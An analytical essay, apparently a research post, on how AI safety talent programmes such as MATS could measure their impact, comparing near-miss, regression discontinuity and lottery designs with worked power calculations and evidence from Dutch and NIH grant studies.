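Even a rejection is sensitive information, since an applicant's employer may not know they were looking for other work. Replacing names with codes helps, but readers can still identify people in small groups. For example, a programme might report that 9 of its 12 fellows with a doctorate found alignment jobs, and report elsewhere that 9 of the 11 with a doctorate in a technical subject did. Anyone who knows the twelfth was a philosopher can work out that the philosopher did not find an alignment job.

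To prevent this, a programme could withhold results for groups of fewer than ten and check that nobody can recover them by subtraction. Combining several rounds or programmes would make the groups larger. Analysts who need more detail could apply for access, as they already do with Clay's dataset. Clay grants access one person at a time and asks people from outside the major safety organisations to explain how they will use the data.

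### Which design answers which question

A complete dataset would still not answer every question. The table compares four ways to use one.

| Design | Whom it compares | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort of all applicants | Applicants with different backgrounds, admitted or not | How well each background predicts success | Confounders |
| Near-miss comparison | The last people admitted and the first people rejected | Roughly how much the programme helps borderline applicants | Those admitted may have been slightly stronger |
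| Regression discontinuity | People on each side of a cutoff, allowing for their scores | The programme's effect at the cutoff | Needs a very large sample and a cutoff that really decided admission |
| Lottery | Borderline applicants who won or lost a random draw | The programme's effect on people in the draw | Selectors give up some control |

A near miss is an applicant who scored just below the line for admission. Suppose the line is 70 points. Applicants just above it average 72 and succeed 60% of the time, while those just below it average 68 and succeed 44% of the time. In a near-miss comparison, the whole gap of 16 percentage points would count as the programme's effect.

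Regression discontinuity also uses the relationship between scores and success on each side of the line. If the success rate rises by one percentage point with each extra point on the application, the difference in scores explains 4 of the 16 percentage points, and the programme's estimated effect is the remaining 12. A lottery needs no such adjustment, because chance alone decides who gets a place.

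The last three designs in the table estimate the effect of a programme, not of a background. Suppose a lottery among borderline applicants had these results:

| | Success with a place | Success without a place | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a PhD | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Applicants without a PhD | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

The programme helped people without a PhD more. Among applicants who did not get a place, the 10-point gap between those with and without a PhD may not be the effect of the PhD itself, because PhDs were not assigned at random. Everyone in the lottery also had a borderline score. If reviewers gave credit for a PhD, applicants without one must have had other strengths to reach the same score, so the gap could understate the effect of a PhD as well as overstate it.

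An analyst who wants to learn which backgrounds predict success needs to follow applicants from each background at every score level, as in the sample of 1,000 above. Measuring the effect of a credential requires changing who gets it. For example, a foundation with more good candidates than doctoral scholarships could award the scholarships by lottery and follow both winners and losers for ten years.

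A quicker experiment would hide applicants' degrees from some reviewers. Two reviewers could score each application, with only one of them, chosen at random, seeing the education section. The difference between their scores would show how much degrees influence reviewers, but not whether degrees make people better researchers. If the programme then admitted people using only the blinded scores, its data on fellows would suffer less from collider bias, because a degree could no longer directly make up for a weakness elsewhere.

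### Early-career grants in the Netherlands

Science funders have kept the kind of records that fellowships would need. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) used records from the Dutch research council to test whether early success leads to later success. The council offers early-career grants of €250,000 to recent PhD graduates. It ranks applicants by review score and funds those with the highest scores.

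Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. These people had nearly identical scores, but their careers diverged:

| | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

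Over eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in funding than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant. If small differences in ability had caused this gap, similar gaps should have appeared between other neighbouring ranks, but Bol and colleagues found none.

Part of the difference arose because near misses applied less often. They had not left academia or moved abroad more often than the winners. Among applicants, about 25% of near misses and 44% of narrow winners won a mid-career grant. If near misses had applied as often as winners, another 5% to 8% of them would probably have won, depending on which of these success rates the extra applicants had. That is a third to a half of the 16-point gap.

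The early grant had no detectable effect on publications or citations. Winners may have done better later because the first grant impressed reviewers, or because it gave winners time to write a better proposal. In both cases, funding and professorships were poor guides to who did better research among people near the funding cutoff. If early selectors in alignment slightly favour people with a PhD, the same process could turn a small advantage into a large one, even if people without one do equally good work.

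The effect may be smaller elsewhere. A later replication covered 14 funding programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, 20% of those who had won an early grant also won a later one, compared with 18% of those who had not. The probability that the true difference was zero or negative was about 9%. The evidence that early winners apply again more often than other applicants was much stronger.

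Programmes could act on this finding without collecting more data. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that good candidates do not wrongly conclude that applying again is pointless. MATS could do this for people who reached its waiting list.

### Near misses who stayed in science

In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed the US National Institutes of Health's main research grant with 561 who narrowly won it. All had applied between 1990 and 2005 and scored within five points of the funding line. The grant was worth an average of $1.3 million over five years. The two groups were similar in earlier publications, citations, experience and everything else the researchers measured.

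Over the next ten years, the near misses and narrow winners who remained active in the NIH system published about the same number of papers. But the near misses' papers had more impact. In the first five years, 16.1% of them were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers.

Near misses were also more likely to leave. A year after the decision, the share still active was 11.2 percentage points lower than among narrow winners. Weaker researchers might have given up after a rejection, which would have made the remaining near misses look better even if nobody had improved. This is survivorship bias, and Wang and colleagues tested for it in three steps:

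1. They calculated how many more narrow winners would have had to leave for the two groups to have equal attrition.
2. They removed that number of narrow winners from the data, choosing those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall. This raised the success rate of the winners who remained.
3. They compared the groups again and found that near misses were still ahead.

Wang and colleagues concluded that dropout could not explain the whole difference, and that failure seemed to have improved those who persevered. The test can fail when the two groups lose different kinds of people, even though it looks strict because it removes the worst winners.

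An invented example shows why. Suppose there are 100 near misses and 100 narrow winners, each group contains 20 excellent researchers, and nobody learns anything from being rejected. Thirty winners leave for reasons unrelated to ability, so 14 of the remaining 70 are excellent. Forty near misses leave, all of them from the weaker 80, so 20 of the remaining 60 are excellent. To equalise attrition, an analyst removes the 10 weakest winners. Now 14 of 60 winners are excellent (23%), against 20 of 60 near misses (33%). The near misses are still ahead because removing weak winners does not bring back the six excellent winners who left.

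Wang and colleagues also used a form of regression discontinuity suited to funders that sometimes depart from the scores. It estimates the effect of funding from which side of the line an applicant's score fell on, not from whether the applicant was funded. They checked for an unusual pile-up of scores at the line, which could mean someone had pushed favoured applicants over it, and found no significant sign of one. These are good safeguards, but they could not correct for who had left, because the comparison of research impact covered only scientists who stayed active.

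The replication across six funders suggests that selection explains the near misses' higher citation impact. They outperformed the narrow winners only when the comparison was limited to people who later reapplied. Within that group, even the papers near misses had published before the first decision tended to have more impact than the winners' papers, and rejection can hardly have caused that difference. Among all applicants near the line, near misses and winners had about the same citation impact. An alignment programme should therefore compare everyone it narrowly admitted with everyone it narrowly rejected before it looks at those who stayed. The claim that early rejection makes researchers stronger is too uncertain to use as career advice.

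### How many people each design needs

Suppose a lottery splits 1,000 borderline applicants evenly and about half of them go on to succeed. The smallest difference that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting is:

2.8 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.089

As in the earlier power calculation, 2.8 is 1.96 + 0.84. The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the variance of an outcome that occurs half the time. The lottery could therefore detect a difference of about 9 percentage points.

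Regression discontinuity needs more people because admission depends on the score. Applicants with high scores are also those with places, so an analyst has trouble separating the effects of the two. The World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations* gives the number of people needed, as a multiple of the number needed for a lottery:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the score and admission. If scores follow a bell curve centred on the cutoff, ρ is about 0.80 and the multiple is 2.75. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008) also uses 2.75 as its standard figure. If scores are evenly spread, the multiple is 4.

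Both figures assume that success rises in a straight line with the score and that the analyst can use every applicant. In practice, analysts often discard people far from the cutoff, where the relationship may not be a straight line. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* used data from four earlier studies and found that the design then needed 9 to 17 times as many people as a randomised trial.

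| Design | People needed to detect 9 points | Difference detectable with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 1,000 | 9 points |
| Regression discontinuity, bell-curve scores | 2,750 | 15 points |
| Regression discontinuity, evenly spread scores | 4,000 | 18 points |
| Regression discontinuity, distant scores discarded | 9,000 to 17,000 | 27 to 37 points |

The samples must be larger still if rejected applicants find a similar programme elsewhere. If 30% of those who lost a lottery joined an equally good fellowship, a true effect of 10 points would appear as 7, and the study would need about twice as many people. Comparing the programme's effects on people from different backgrounds is even harder. Even if half of the 1,000 people in the lottery had a PhD, the effects on the two halves would have to differ by about 18 points for the study to detect the difference.

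One MATS round is far too small for any of this. A comparison of the 60 fellows who only just got in with the 63 people on the waiting list could detect only a difference of about 25 percentage points or more. Reaching 1,000 people would take about eight such rounds.

MATS's admissions process also makes it hard to estimate the fellowship's effect by comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff. Before summer 2026, each research stream reviewed its own applications, so those rounds have no single cutoff. MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time that summer, but the cutoff, at roughly the top 600, decided only who reached the mentors. Suppose 10% of people just above it got an offer and nobody below it did. If the fellowship raised a person's chance of success by 15 percentage points, the success rate would be only 1.5 points higher just above the cutoff than just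 below it, a difference too small for any realistic sample to detect.

### A proposal to use existing records

The evaluator who audited 17 talent programmes in 2026 proposed a regression discontinuity study of past applicants. Programmes would take their old application scores and look up what people on both sides of the cutoff were doing. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Both are largely public, so the study would not depend on survey responses. The evaluator recognised that single programmes were too small and suggested pooling them, or comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out if pooling proved impossible.

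Others in the discussion wanted a stronger test, in which MATS would choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Kidd, who thinks time is short, replied that even slightly weaker fellows could do serious harm by wasting the best mentors' time. That objection doesn't apply to the original proposal, which would leave every cohort unchanged.

Kidd also pointed out that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that MATS cannot make them accept anyone. But mentors can still choose under a lottery, as they did in Athey and Palikot's study, where they picked both candidates in each draw. An alignment mentor with three places could fill two freely and name two people for a lottery for the third. The study of the Polish online course also guaranteed places to some people, the first 100 to register, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

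Someone who had selected participants for ML4Good raised a more difficult objection. They said that in a group of 15, the best three often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and a study of borderline applicants would never include those three. The evaluator replied that the best candidates are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so the programme may change more careers among borderline applicants.

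This reply is only partly convincing. Suppose a top candidate's career is worth 100 units and the programme raises their chance of entering the field from 90% to 95%, an expected gain of 5 units. A borderline candidate's career is worth 5 units and the programme raises their chance from 40% to 70%, an expected gain of 1.5 units. The programme is more likely to change the borderline candidate's career but does more good through the top candidate. A study at the cutoff can help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, as the evaluator said, but not whether the programme should exist.

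Kidd's objection that results come slowly matters less for a study of past applicants, because many of them applied years ago. The evaluator suggested also measuring how long each person took to find a first safety job, which would fit MATS's aim of speeding people up. Another option raised in the discussion was to have experts judge research at the end of the programme. That would give faster results, but rejected applicants would have no such research to judge unless they were given the same task.

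Several people worried that a study of a small cohort could detect only large effects, and that readers might take a null result to mean the programme did not work. One reply was that a null result would not show this, and that analysts can still learn from a small study if they report the range of plausible effects. Pooling data from several programmes would narrow that range, but the average might not apply to any one of them.

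Pooling also requires scores that mean the same thing. A manager experienced in technical hiring described a panel whose members had different ideas of a strong candidate, which the final scores did not show. Programmes could check for this by comparing different reviewers' scores for the same application and by asking each reviewer to write down separately what they were looking for.

For applicants near the cutoff, a lottery for the last few places seems no less fair than a ranking that another set of reviewers might have reversed. A lottery can seem unfair because the best applicant could lose a place by chance, but limiting it to the last few places would protect anyone whom reviewers clearly preferred. Defenders of lotteries answered that the order of applicants near the cutoff is already mostly noise, and that a programme could explain the rules in advance and give unsuccessful applicants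 in the lottery a certificate saying they had qualified.

Under the evaluator's design, a programme could analyse its old records privately and publish only if the results were good. A lottery planned in advance would avoid this weakness. Publicly registering the outcomes and analysis before anyone looks at the data would also make selective publication harder. Athey and Palikot registered both of their trials, and a research ethics office at Stanford approved them.

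The best first step is probably to compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out across several programmes, including each mentor's last choice and first reserve where those records exist. This would be cheap, and it could reveal a very large effect or rule one out. If the result is unclear, a programme could hold a lottery for a few places in each round and combine the results across rounds.

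### Projects under way in 2026

ML4Good has gone further than most programmes. The assessment it published after the audit gives the survey's response rate, an estimate for people who did not answer, the full cost per outcome and the main limitations. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the cohorts began.

MATS wants its new impact analyst to combine automatically collected data with answers from fellows, mentors and research managers, and to have random samples of informed evaluators check the results. The job advertisement sets "counterfactual, marginal impact" as the standard, rather than simple counts of outcomes. MATS also wants the analyst to consolidate old data from selecting fellows, which could provide the scores for a near-miss study. However, the advertisement mentions following only fellows. Unless the analyst also follows rejected applicants,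 MATS will have much better data on its alumni but still no comparison group.

Kairos, a non-profit that helps people move into AI safety and policy, is building a shared database called Talent Commons. According to its job advertisement for a *Head of Talent Operations*, the database will let programmes such as MATS, GovAI and Horizon find promising people in one another's records. People will have to consent to being included. Its advertisement for a *Contract Software Engineer* describes dashboards for participants, search tools for organisations and a way to import existing application records.

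Talent Commons could solve some practical problems of a study across programmes, such as recognising the same person in several sets of records. But its purpose is recruitment, and people who have given up on AI safety have little reason to join or keep their details current. If researchers used it without tracing those people, they would reproduce survivorship bias on a larger scale. Kairos could reduce this risk by asking for separate consent to long-term research and continuing to follow people who no longer want job offers.

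Coefficient Giving has noted that applicants for its career grants monitor their results in very different ways, and says it is considering an internal project to set and share clearer standards. A funder is well placed to do this because it can require every programme it supports to use the same definitions and can pay to follow up with rejected applicants.
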